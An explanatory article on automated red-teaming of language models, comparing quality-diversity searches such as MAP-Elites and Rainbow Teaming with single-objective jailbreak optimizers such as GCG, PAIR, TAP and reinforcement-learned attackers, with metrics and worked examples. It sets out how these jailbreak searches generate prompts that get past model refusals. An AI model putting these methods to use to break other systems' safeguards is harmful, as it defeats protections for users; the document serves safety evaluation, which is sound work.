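# Quality-diversity search and single-objective optimization for finding the hazards of an AI model

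## What is a hazard space, and what does it mean to search one?

Automated red-teaming uses software to find inputs that make an AI model behave dangerously. A program writes a candidate prompt, runs the model on it, scores the response for harm, and uses the score to decide what to try next. A single-objective optimizer tries only to raise that score, and ends with the most harmful result it could find. A quality-diversity search sorts its results by kind and keeps the most harmful of each kind, so the tester can see the range of hazards it found. The method comes from evolutionary computation, where researchers used it to design robots and find ways for them to walk, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

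A model's hazard space is the set of dangerous behaviors or capabilities it could show, sorted by features the tester chooses, such as the type of harm and the manner of the request. A tester might have only 1,000 runs to find out which of these the model will show. Each run reveals one point in the space, and the tester has to decide where to look next.

### The parts of a search

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mapped the harmful responses of three language models. The model under test is the *target*, and one run of the target on one candidate prompt is a *query*. Each search had a budget of 15,000 queries. The *judge*, which scores the responses, can be a person, a trained classifier or a language model. In this study, two other language models scored every response from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, including fraud, malware and self-harm. The highest category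 score became the candidate's *fitness*, the number that the search is meant to raise. An *evaluation* is the query and the calls that create the candidate and score the result, so each evaluation in this study involved several models.

A yes-or-no verdict from the judge is enough to count failures, but a search needs a graded score, or at least a ranking, to distinguish a near miss from a flat refusal.

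Fitness measures how bad a result is, and the *descriptor* records what kind of result it is. Munshi and colleagues had a language model rate each prompt on two scales: how indirectly it makes its request and how much authority it claims. They divided each scale into 25 steps, giving a grid of 625 *cells*, one for each combination of descriptor values. The stored map is the *archive*, and the best candidate found so far in a cell is that cell's *elite*. The budget averages 24 queries per cell.

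The type of harm is not one of the two scales. It affects only the fitness, which uses the highest of the ten scores, so a fraud prompt and a malware prompt with the same phrasing compete for one cell, and only the fitter prompt is kept. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a grid with ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Both teams searched for harmful responses, but their grids would divide the same failures into different kinds, and no fact about the target determines which division is right.

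### Two problems

Write X for the set of all possible candidates, f(x) for the fitness of candidate x, d(x) for its descriptor, and Z for the set of descriptor values. Single-objective search has one problem to solve:

x* = arg max f(x), over all x in X.

Quality-diversity search has one such problem for every kind:

for each z in Z, x*(z) = arg max f(x), over all x in X with d(x) = z.

In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) used robots to explain how their algorithm, MAP-Elites, differs from an ordinary optimizer. An ordinary optimizer looks for the fastest robot overall, while MAP-Elites looks for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight, such as tall and heavy or tall and light. Some combinations have no answer because physics may rule out a robot of that height and weight, so *Accelerated Quality-Diversity through Massive Parallelism*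 (2022) states the goal only for *achievable* descriptor values (here, height and weight).

In principle, solving the larger problem also solves the smaller one, because the elite with the highest fitness in the whole archive is x*. Mouret and Clune therefore count their kind of algorithm as a superset of optimizers. With 1,000 queries this is no longer guaranteed, because queries used to fill uninteresting parts of the map can't be used to look for the worst failure. An archive can also be built from an optimizer's run by recording every candidate it tried, sorting them into cells afterwards, and keeping the best in each. Mouret and Clune did this with their comparison algorithms, and testers can use the same method to score any search as if it had produced an archive.

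In *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) give two reasons not to run a separate optimizer for each cell. First, the searcher often learns a candidate's descriptor only by evaluating it, so an optimizer devoted to one cell would throw away every candidate that landed in another. Second, good solutions for neighboring cells are likely to resemble each other, so a solution found in one cell can help the search find a better one in a neighboring cell. These reasons suggest that solving all the problems together is likely to be faster than solving them one by one, which they call the central hypothesis of the field. The hypothesis is empirical and could hold for walking robots but fail for prompts.

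### Scoring an archive

Suppose the tester cares about three harms and three ways of asking. The fitness values below are invented, and the tester treats any value above 0.5 as harmful. To make Archive A, the tester ran an optimizer and sorted its record into cells at the end.

| Archive A | Direct request | Role play | Claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Malware | empty | 0.30 | empty |
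| Harassment | empty | empty | empty |

Its maximum fitness is 0.95. Its *coverage*, the share of cells that hold a candidate, is 4 out of 9, or 44 percent. Its *QD-score*, the sum of the fitness values of all elites, is 0.20 + 0.95 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 1.85. One cell is above the threshold.

Archive B comes from a quality-diversity search with the same number of queries.

| Archive B | Direct request | Role play | Claimed authority |
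|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Malware | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Harassment | 0.20 | 0.75 | empty |

A third archive, C, has a candidate in all nine cells, and each candidate scores 0.45. With C included, the best archive depends on which measure is used.

| | Maximum | Coverage | QD-score | Cells above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive A | 0.95 | 44% | 1.85 | 1 |
| Archive B | 0.75 | 89% | 3.35 | 4 |
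| Archive C | 0.45 | 100% | 4.05 | 0 |

Archive A contains the worst single failure, but archive B contains four kinds of failure and A only one. Archive C has the highest coverage and QD-score even though it contains nothing harmful, because coverage doesn't depend on fitness and many mediocre fitness values can outweigh a few alarming ones in the QD-score.

This happens with real models too. On the 625-cell grid of Munshi and colleagues, the search against GPT-5-Mini filled 72 percent of the cells and had a QD-score of 213.2, but no cell exceeded 0.5, the threshold for counting as harmful. The search against GPT-OSS-20B filled only 36 percent and had a lower QD-score of 165.8, but 146 of its cells exceeded 0.5. In their text, Munshi and colleagues call GPT-5-Mini's QD-score the lowest of the three targets, but their table ranks it second. Counting harmful cells also has a weakness, because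 the count depends on the threshold. GPT-5-Mini's fitness averaged 0.47 and peaked at exactly 0.50, so most of its filled cells would have counted as harmful if the threshold had been 0.4.

Pugh and colleagues introduced the QD-score in a 2015 conference paper and made it the main measure in *Quality Diversity* (2016), a larger study of simulated robots in mazes. The score is the sum of the best fitness in each cell, with empty cells counting as zero. Fitness therefore must not be negative, or filling a cell could lower the score. In the easiest maze, a perfect archive would have scored 1,024,000, with 1,000 points in each of 1,024 cells. One run of MAP-Elites filled every cell but scored only about 421,000, because many of its robots drove around inside a dead end. The score also assumes that every part of the map matters equally, as the 2016 study acknowledges. That is reasonable for styles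 of driving, but in a hazard space it gives a rude remark the same weight as working malware, unless the tester defines fitness to reflect the difference in severity. Coverage, QD-score and maximum fitness remain the standard measures, and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) still uses them to evaluate its algorithms.

Red-teaming papers more often report an *attack success rate*, the share of tested prompts that draw out a harmful response. If the optimizer behind archive A used 900 of its 1,000 queries on small variations of the fraud role play, and only those 900 worked, its attack success rate would be 90 percent even though it had found only one kind of failure. The rate depends just as much on which prompts are counted. Samvelyan and colleagues measured it over the 100 elites of a finished archive and got about 92 percent against two older Llama models. Those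 elites had survived 2,000 rounds of search, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the search succeeded along the way.

Retries can inflate the rate further. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89 percent and another 31 percent. The first method succeeded on a harmful request if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second got only one response per request. A prompt that works one time in a hundred has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses more random, and got at least one harmful response for 83 percent of the requests. Success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. The same is true of fitness in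 a cell, where a prompt that usually fails can become the elite because of one lucky response.

### What the search is for

A tester may only want to prove that a serious failure exists. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism because it does not measure anything. One confirmed case is enough, so coverage does not matter, and an optimizer that uses its whole budget on a single real weakness does not waste it.

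Mapping where failures lie is more demanding, because the tester wants to find many kinds of failure. The natural measure is the number of harmful cells, together with the number of queries tried in the cells that look safe. Samvelyan and colleagues wanted to diagnose models in this way, and they also fine-tuned models on the prompts they found so that the models would refuse similar ones. Training data has to be varied, because training on many rewordings of one attack doesn't protect a model against other attacks. It also has to be plentiful, and an archive with one elite per cell yields only as many examples as it has cells.

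To estimate a model's best performance on a dangerous task, the judge bases fitness on success at the task, such as how far an agent gets in a simulated break-in, rather than on how harmful the wording is. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The search therefore looks for the maximum score, but a success must be repeatable to count as reliable. The best result found is also only a lower bound, since an untried prompt might do better. Variety helps only if it leads the search to a higher maximum.

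### Willing and able

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) distinguishes what a model can do from its propensity to do it, and asks developers to test for both. The same distinction separates the purposes of a hazard search. A refusal failure, in which the model complies with a request it should have turned down, reflects its propensity. A dangerous capability is something harmful the model is able to do, even if it refuses every request to do it. The paper proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned, so refusals don't count as a defense at that stage of the assessment.

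*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that most automated judges of the time gave high scores to responses in which the model was willing to help but could not say anything useful. A search that optimizes such a score will fill its archive with compliant but useless responses. For *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then applied eight published jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's refusals) and marked the answers. Every jailbreak got past the mathematics guardrails, and accuracy fell by as much as 92 percent. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later found that more capable models keep more of their performance when a jailbreak succeeds, so a compliant response from a strong model is better evidence of real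 danger than the same response from a weak one.

Neither kind of search can measure propensity in the strict sense. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensity as a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way, and models it differently from ability. More ability never lowers the chance of success at a task, but a tendency such as risk aversion can lower it by being too strong or too weak. The curve for the chance of success therefore rises to a band of suitable values and then falls. To place a model on such a curve, a tester needs its behavior over a range of situations chosen without regard to the outcome. Both kinds of search choose prompts for the harm they bring out, so the results cannot show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

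The tester must therefore decide what f measures before running the first query. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, keeps separate scores for what a model knows, how well it resists an attacker, and how harmful its answers are. It does not add them up, because they have different units and none of them determines the others. A search, however, needs a single ordering to decide which of two candidates to keep. If f rewards only compliance, a high value in the malware row of archive B may mean only that the target agreed to help and wrote code that does not run. If f rewards only working code, a low value may mean either that the target cannot write it or that it can but refused.

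## How does MAP-Elites build a map, and how does Rainbow Teaming apply it?

MAP-Elites builds its archive by altering candidates it already holds and keeping each altered copy that is the best of its kind so far. Mouret and Clune posted their 2015 paper as a preliminary draft because other researchers were already using the algorithm and wanted a description to cite. In February 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues adapted the algorithm to write prompts that test language models. They called their method Rainbow Teaming, and several teams have since modified it.

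### The algorithm

The tester first chooses a fitness function, the descriptor, and the number of steps on each axis of the grid. The default version of MAP-Elites then works as follows.

1. Create a batch of random candidates, run them, and put each in the cell that matches its descriptor. If two land in the same cell, keep the fitter one.
2. Pick a filled cell at random. Its elite becomes the parent.
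3. Make a copy of the parent and change it at random, or combine it with parts of another elite. The result is the child.
4. Run the child and record its fitness and its descriptor.
5. If the child's cell is empty, or if the child is fitter than the elite there, store the child and discard the old elite. Otherwise discard the child.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out or the archive meets a set condition, such as a certain share of filled cells.

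A weak elite is as likely to become a parent as a strong one, because step 2 ignores fitness. The child then competes only with the elite of the cell where it lands, which may be far from its parent's cell.

Suppose a grid has two harms and three ways of asking, and the starting batch has filled three of its six cells: fraud by direct request (0.20), fraud by role play (0.50) and malware by direct request (0.10). The numbers are invented. Four iterations might go like this.

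| Iteration | Parent | Child's cell | Child's fitness | Elite already there | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud, direct (0.20) | Fraud, claimed authority | 0.15 | none | Child stored |
| 2 | Fraud, role play (0.50) | Fraud, role play | 0.40 | 0.50 | Child discarded |
| 3 | Fraud, claimed authority (0.15) | Fraud, role play | 0.70 | 0.50 | Child replaces elite |
| 4 | Malware, direct (0.10) | Malware, direct | 0.10 | 0.10 | Tie |

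The prompt stored in iteration 1 is worse than its parent, so a search that kept only its best candidate would have discarded it. MAP-Elites keeps it because its cell was empty, and two iterations later it produces the best prompt in the archive. It was a *stepping stone*, a candidate in one cell that helps the search reach a better one in another. After seven queries, coverage has risen to four of the six cells and the QD-score to 1.15, from 0.80 after the starting batch.

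The tie in iteration 4 shows a small inconsistency in the published pseudocode. The code replaces an elite only if its fitness is strictly lower than the child's, but the comment beside that line reads "lower or equal". This hardly matters when fitness is a robot's speed, because exact ties are rare. A judge, however, may give hundreds of refusals the same score of zero. If the child wins ties, the elite in such a cell keeps changing and gives the search fresh wording to work from; otherwise, the first prompt stays until one scores higher.

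Two malware cells are still empty after the fourth iteration. The archive doesn't show whether no candidate of that kind exists or whether, as Mouret and Clune also note can happen, one exists and the search failed to produce it.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a forerunner of Rainbow Teaming that followed this ordinary order of steps. MADRID looked for starting positions in which a team of trained football-playing agents would blunder. It shifted the players and the ball at random, then used the ball's new coordinates to place the result in one of 160 areas of the pitch. It found some positions from which the agents shot into their own goal. Coordinates show exactly where a child belongs, but a prompt has none, so a person or a classifier would have to decide whether it counts as role play.

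### Rainbow Teaming's change to the order of steps

Samvelyan and colleagues avoided that decision by choosing the destination cell before creating the child. The ten risk categories on their grid include criminal planning, self-harm and cybercrime, and the ten attack styles include slang, misspellings and emotional manipulation. Each iteration begins by drawing a destination cell and a parent, with every elite in the archive equally likely to be the parent. In the paper's example, the parent is a criminal-planning prompt written as a role play, and the destination is fraud with misspellings.

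A language model called the *mutator* rewrites the parent twice, first to move it to the new risk category and then to give it the new style. The program drops the child if its wording is too close to the parent's, and otherwise sends it to the target. The judge, also a language model, compares the target's response to the child with its response to the current elite in the destination cell, and picks the more harmful one. The judge receives only the responses, not the prompts, and votes several times with the order swapped, because such judges can favor whichever response comes first. If the new response wins, the child replaces the elite. Llama 2 70B served as both mutator and judge.

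Mouret and Clune wrote that a search cannot aim at a particular cell, because nobody knows in advance which robot blueprint will produce a given height and weight. If it could, they added, an exhaustive search of the cells would be enough and MAP-Elites would be unnecessary. Using a language model as the mutator removes part of this difficulty, because a tester can ask it for a fraud prompt in slang. But the first such prompt is unlikely to be the most harmful one possible, so Samvelyan and colleagues still kept an archive and reused its elites. Versions of their method that did not reuse elites across cells did worse.

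The paper gives three reasons for choosing the destination cell first. The search needs no classifier, which might make mistakes. It doesn't miss whole categories that the mutator would seldom produce unprompted. And it can direct queries to cells that don't yet have an effective prompt.

However, Rainbow Teaming does not check that the mutator followed its instructions before adding a prompt to the archive. If the mutator is asked for a fraud prompt in slang but writes one in plain English, the prompt still goes into the slang cell. Full coverage therefore shows only that the mutator wrote something for every cell. Llama Guard, one of the two classifiers that measured the final results, partly checked for this problem, because it counted a success only if the response was harmful in the cell's risk category. Neither classifier checked the attack style, so the risk category labels in a finished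 archive are better supported than the attack style labels.

With the pairwise judge, an elite is a prompt that has won a comparison, whereas in MAP-Elites it is the solution with the highest fitness in its cell. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons because language models agree with people more often when they compare two responses than when they grade one. Also, if a score has a fixed maximum, no later prompt can beat one that reaches it. The program records Llama Guard's probability that the response is unsafe as each elite's fitness, but uses it only to choose destinations. A cell's recorded fitness can therefore fall when a child wins the comparison but gets a lower probability from Llama Guard.

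### The sign in the sampling formula

The text of the paper says that the search favors destinations with low fitness. The printed pseudocode gives the chance of choosing cell z as

p(z) ∝ exp(F(z) / t),

where F(z) is the cell's recorded fitness and t, the *temperature*, controls how strong the preference is. This formula favors cells with *high* fitness, although the comment next to it says "Bias towards low fitness archive cells". The exponent needs a minus sign to match the text. At the paper's temperature of 0.1 the sign makes an enormous difference, as a grid of only three cells shows.

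| Fitness of the cell | Chance with a minus sign | Chance as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.2% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.03% | 98.2% |

The error is probably only in the printed formula. A search that followed it would almost never visit its weak cells, and would have been very unlikely to end with harmful prompts in nine cells out of ten. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024), which presents a successor method, gives the rule with exp((1 − F) / T), where T is again the temperature. The 1 multiplies every cell's weight by the same factor and cancels out, which leaves the minus sign that the original lacks.

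Even with the right sign, such a low temperature can concentrate the search on a few cells. Suppose 99 cells have reached a fitness of 0.9 and one is stuck at 0.1. The formula then sends about 97 percent of all further attempts to the stuck cell. This is useful if an attempt there eventually succeeds, but it wastes queries if the target reliably refuses such requests. Ruby Teaming uses the same temperature and ended with no successful prompts in one of its 11 risk categories, so that category's ten cells may have received many of its later attempts.

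### Results from 2024

Samvelyan and colleagues used GPT-4 to measure the success rate of about 92 percent mentioned earlier, on the 100-prompt archives they built against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. They ran each search for 2,000 iterations and repeated it three times. The rate was 98 percent for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, two other small open models of the time. Each iteration handled a batch of 16 to 64 prompts, so each search used far more than 2,000 queries.

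The 92 percent applies to a model without a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The team searched again after giving Llama 2-chat 7B a system prompt that stressed safety, which the developer had already withdrawn because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The success rate was 51 percent according to GPT-4 and 74 percent according to Llama Guard, a gap of 23 points, compared with 3 points without a system prompt. Four of the paper's authors labeled 100 responses from a mix of these archives by hand and found 70 percent harmful, compared with 66 percent according to GPT-4 and 77 percent according to Llama Guard.

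Many of the prompts worked on models that the search had never queried. If a prompt counted as successful when any of four responses was harmful, an archive was on average about half as successful against a new model as against the one it was built for. Success varied widely between pairs of models. Prompts found against Llama 3-Instruct 8B succeeded 82 percent of the time on Mistral 7B, while prompts found against Mistral 7B succeeded 1 percent of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B. An archive built against a weak model can therefore make a stronger one look almost completely safe.

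The same loop works with other axes. For a cybersecurity test, Rainbow Teaming used ten attacker tactics, such as stealing data or avoiding detection, and ten ranges of prompt length as its axes. An automatic evaluator rated every prompt in the finished archives a success against all four targets. Human experts agreed on 94 percent of the prompts against the most vulnerable target but only 80 percent for two others.

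All these target models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are evidence about the method rather than about current models. According to Samvelyan, the method helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

### Training on the archive

The paper also tested whether fine-tuning on the prompts in an archive can make the model safer. The team built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, with 1,500 prompts in total, and set aside three archives (300 prompts) for testing. Llama 2-chat 70B wrote a safe refusal to each of the other 1,200 prompts, and the team fine-tuned the 7B model on these pairs of prompts and refusals.

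The success rate on the 300 held-out prompts fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent, or about one prompt. The model kept most of its general ability. Its score fell from 22.4 to 21.9 percent on a test of school mathematics, and from 41.2 to 40.5 percent on a broad test of knowledge. The team then ran the whole search again on the retrained model. After 2,000 iterations, 39 percent of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

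Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The held-out prompts came from the same search against the same original model as the training prompts, so they resembled the prompts the model had just learned to refuse. The new search could adapt to the retrained model and look for weaknesses the training had missed. A developer who reported only the first number would have claimed to have almost completely fixed a model that still failed in 39 of 100 cells. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of searching and training to lower the second number, but did not run them.

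### Memory, more prompts per cell, and no grid

When a child wins a cell in Rainbow Teaming, it replaces the old prompt, and the cell keeps no record of what made the new one better. Ruby Teaming, released in June 2024, gives each cell a memory of its three most recent successful prompts and a short critique of each, written by another language model. The mutator receives this history when it rewrites a prompt in the cell's attack style.

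After 3,000 iterations against Llama 2-chat 7B, 74 percent of Ruby Teaming's prompts succeeded, compared with 54 percent of Rainbow Teaming's. Ruby Teaming's successes were also spread more evenly over the risk categories. Extending its memory beyond three prompts did not help. After 1,000 iterations, the success rate was 62 percent with a memory of two prompts, 65 percent with three, and 49 percent with four.

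The 54 percent is far below the roughly 92 percent the original paper reported for the same target. Toh and colleagues say they could not precisely reproduce the original results, and mainly blame their mutator, which had 7 billion parameters instead of the original's 70 billion. They also used different starting prompts, risk categories and classifiers, so the mutator may not explain the whole shortfall. Their experiment shows that memory helps a weak mutator, but a strong one might gain less, and they did not have the computing power to test this.

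*Ferret* (Pala and colleagues, 2024) belongs to the same line of work and still keeps one elite in each cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) describes Ferret as an incremental gain in efficiency and diversity, though it presents a competing method. *RedTWIZ* (2025) adapts Ferret's ten-by-ten archive to whole conversations, so each cell holds a set of prompts for successive turns. Its fitness score mainly reflects whether the target writes malicious code.

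RainbowPlus drops the rule of one elite per cell. In each iteration, the mutator writes 20 candidates for the chosen cell, and the program removes near-duplicates. The judge then scores each response by its probability of being unsafe, and every candidate that scores above 0.6 joins the cell without replacing the prompts already there. This also weakens the objection to scores with a fixed maximum, because the program never has to decide which of two top-scoring prompts is better.

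With 1,000 iterations against Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 distinct prompts on average, while Rainbow Teaming kept 100. For a fairer comparison of success rates, Dang and colleagues also picked out the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. On one set of starting prompts, these succeeded 95.55 percent of the time against Ministral-8B, and Rainbow Teaming's prompts 54.36 percent. The gap was widest against Gemma-2-9b, with 89.04 percent against 2.84 percent on another starting set. (That Rainbow Teaming scores about 54 percent here and in the Ruby Teaming paper is a coincidence, since the targets and classifiers differ.)

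These comparisons give each method the same number of iterations, but one iteration of RainbowPlus can try 20 candidates, so they do not show which method finds more with the same number of queries. The 10,418 prompts also fill the same 100 cells, at about 104 per cell, so they do not show that RainbowPlus found a hundred times as many kinds of failure. Keeping many prompts in each cell is still an improvement for training a model, because the size of the grid no longer limits the number of examples.

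Every method described so far depends on a list of categories written before the search began. If a failure fits none of them, the search either puts it in the wrong cell or never finds it. ToxSearch-S, the method in Shelar and Desell's *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), doesn't use such a list. It sorts prompts into groups, called *species*, during the search. The fittest member of each species is its leader and serves as its elite.

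To decide where a new prompt belongs, the program measures its distance from every leader:

distance = 0.7 × (difference in the meaning of the prompts) + 0.3 × (difference in the responses).

Both differences run from 0 to 1. The first comes from numerical representations of the two prompts, and the second from eight scores that Perspective API, a tool for detecting abusive language, gives the two responses. The prompt joins the species of the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25. Suppose it differs from that leader by 0.2 in meaning. If the responses differ by 0.1, the distance is 0.17 and the prompt joins, but if they differ by 0.5, the distance is 0.29 and it does not.

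Prompts that fit no existing species go into a reserve of up to 500. The program regularly looks for groups among them, so an odd prompt can start a new species instead of being lost. Two species merge when their leaders come within 0.25 of each other. When a species grows beyond 25 members, the program removes the least fit from the active population. If a species has supplied parents for seven generations without improving, the program freezes it and uses its queries elsewhere.

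This design can reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to list, but without a fixed grid there is no total number of cells against which to measure coverage, and two runs may sort the same target's failures differently. In the smaller experiment in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), five runs each ended with between 12 and 28 mature species. The tester also still has to choose what counts as different, by setting the weights, the threshold of 0.25 and the eight scores. Those scores all concern the tone and content of language. Polite, accurate instructions for committing fraud might barely affect them, so the search could miss such instructions both as a separate species and as a harmful response.

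## How do single-objective optimizers search, and why do they narrow?

Red-teamers have used three main kinds of single-objective optimizer on language models. The first edits a prompt piece by piece using the target model's gradients, the second has another language model rewrite failed prompts, and the third trains a language model to write attacks. Each method raises one score and tends to end with few kinds of attack.

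### Editing tokens with gradients

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a string of *tokens* (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) that the search can alter. GCG doesn't score harm directly. It minimizes

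L = −log p(target opening, given the request and the suffix),

where the target opening is a short phrase in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. A model that has begun by agreeing will probably go on to answer. Each step of the search works as follows.

1. For every position in the suffix, use the gradient of L to list the replacement tokens that look most likely to lower it.
2. Make a batch of copies of the prompt, and in each copy change one randomly chosen position to a random token from its list.
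3. Run the model on every copy and keep the copy with the lowest L.

GCG needs the model's weights to compute gradients, so it cannot run directly on a model that a company offers only as a service. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on open models and then tried them on commercial ones. GCG also needs many queries, about 256,000 for one harmful request when it runs for 500 steps with 512 copies per step.

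One run can search for a single suffix that works on many requests. The program adds up the losses for several requests and includes another request whenever the suffix works on all the current ones. On a grid with harms as rows and ways of asking as columns, that suffix might fill a whole column with the same trick.

### Rewriting by an attacker model

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a method that needs only the target's responses. A second language model, the attacker, receives one harmful objective and writes a prompt to achieve it. The target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a success. If it doesn't, the program adds the prompt, the answer and the verdict to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker tries again. The run ends at the first success or after a set number of steps.

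Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, with at most three steps each, so one objective used at most 90 queries. They repeated this for each of 100 harmful behaviors on a public list. Against the models of 2023 and early 2024, successful runs took between 10 and 56 queries on average, depending on the target. Because PAIR stops at the first success, it saves queries but doesn't search for the most harmful response or for a second way to get a harmful response.

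*Tree of Attacks* (2023) extended PAIR into a tree search called TAP. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes its loop. In each round, the attacker rewrites every current prompt in several ways. A language model discards the rewrites that have drifted from the objective, the target answers the rest, and an evaluator scores them from 0 to 10, with 10 counting as success. Only the W highest-scoring prompts enter the next round.

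This pruning can remove variety quickly. Suppose W is 3 and the current set holds a fictional story, a claim of authority and a prompt in slang. The rewrites of the story score 7, 7 and 6, those of the claim 5, 4 and 2, and those of the slang prompt 3, 1 and 1, so the next round starts from three fictional stories. MAP-Elites would have kept the best claim and the best slang prompt in their own cells, where either could have become a stepping stone.

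### Training an attacker

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights. The attacker writes a batch of prompts, the target answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The training program then makes the high-scoring prompts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. In *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) write the attacker's objective as

maximize E[R(y)], over prompts y that the attacker writes,

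where R(y) is the average toxicity of the target's responses to y. The tester needs the attacker's weights but only the target's responses.

A single run can cover many harms if the attacker's instructions name the harm. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained one attacker this way and scored each attack against its own goal. Such a run produces a model that can keep writing prompts.

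| Method | What the search optimizes | Access to the target | Harms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Probability of an agreeing opening | Weights and gradients | One, or many with a shared suffix |
| PAIR | Judge's yes-or-no verdict | Responses | One |
| TAP | Evaluator's score from 0 to 10 | Responses | One |
| Reinforcement learning | Average reward of the attacker's prompts | Responses | One, or many if the instructions name the harm |

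### Why maximizing expected reward removes variety

GCG and TAP lose variety when they discard candidates. A trained attacker loses it because of the objective itself. Let p(x) be the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, and r(x) the reward for x. The expected reward is

Σ p(x) r(x),

which is a weighted average of the rewards. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, and it equals that value only if all the probability lies on prompts with the highest reward. If the best prompt scores 0.90 and another scores 0.89, any probability on the other lowers the total. If two prompts tie for first place, the attacker can use either or both without changing its expected reward, so it gains nothing from variety even when variety costs nothing.

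Most training programs therefore subtract a penalty when the attacker departs from a reference model, usually the attacker as it was before training. Write q(x) for the reference model's probability of writing x, and λ (lambda) for the weight of the penalty. The objective becomes

maximize Σ p(x) r(x) − λ Σ p(x) log[p(x) / q(x)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one prompt to another must not change the total, so r(x) − λ log[p(x) / q(x)] must have the same value for every prompt. Solving for p(x) gives

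p*(x) = q(x) exp(r(x) / λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the attacker can write only three prompts, each a different kind of real failure. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at λ = 0.5 | Optimum at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fraud, role play | 0.9 | 20% | 27.8% | 99.0% |
| B: malware, claimed authority | 0.8 | 30% | 34.1% | 1.0% |
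| C: harassment, direct request | 0.6 | 50% | 38.1% | 0.00008% |
| Expected reward | | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

With the heavy penalty, the attacker still writes all three prompts often, but its expected reward barely improves. With the light penalty, its expected reward is almost the highest possible, and a tester who draws 1,000 prompts should expect about 990 copies of A, ten of B and none of C. B is only 0.1 less harmful than A, but under the light penalty that gap multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by e⁵, or about 148.

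*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because no option's probability reaches zero. The mathematics is right, but a tester with 1,000 queries will almost certainly not see an option whose probability is below one in a million. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem better. It says that the expected-reward objective creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only opposes it, so the result depends on careful tuning.

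A heavy penalty also preserves only the variety that the reference model already had. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.5, training can make a prompt at most about seven times as likely. So an attack that the reference model produces once in a million attempts will stay very rare, however harmful it is.

### Tava's three runs

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found that their trained attackers settled on a narrow set of framings. They trained the attackers with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a group of prompts for each harmful request, and the program compares each prompt's reward with the group's average. They tried two ways to keep the attacker's choice of tokens more random. One raised a measure of difference in meaning from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered the attack success rate from 84 to 73 percent, and the other changed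 neither by much. The attackers varied their wording more than their strategy. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), which studies attacks on agents, a likely cause of such a plateau is that the attacker gets the same reward for repeating a known strategy as for discovering a new one.

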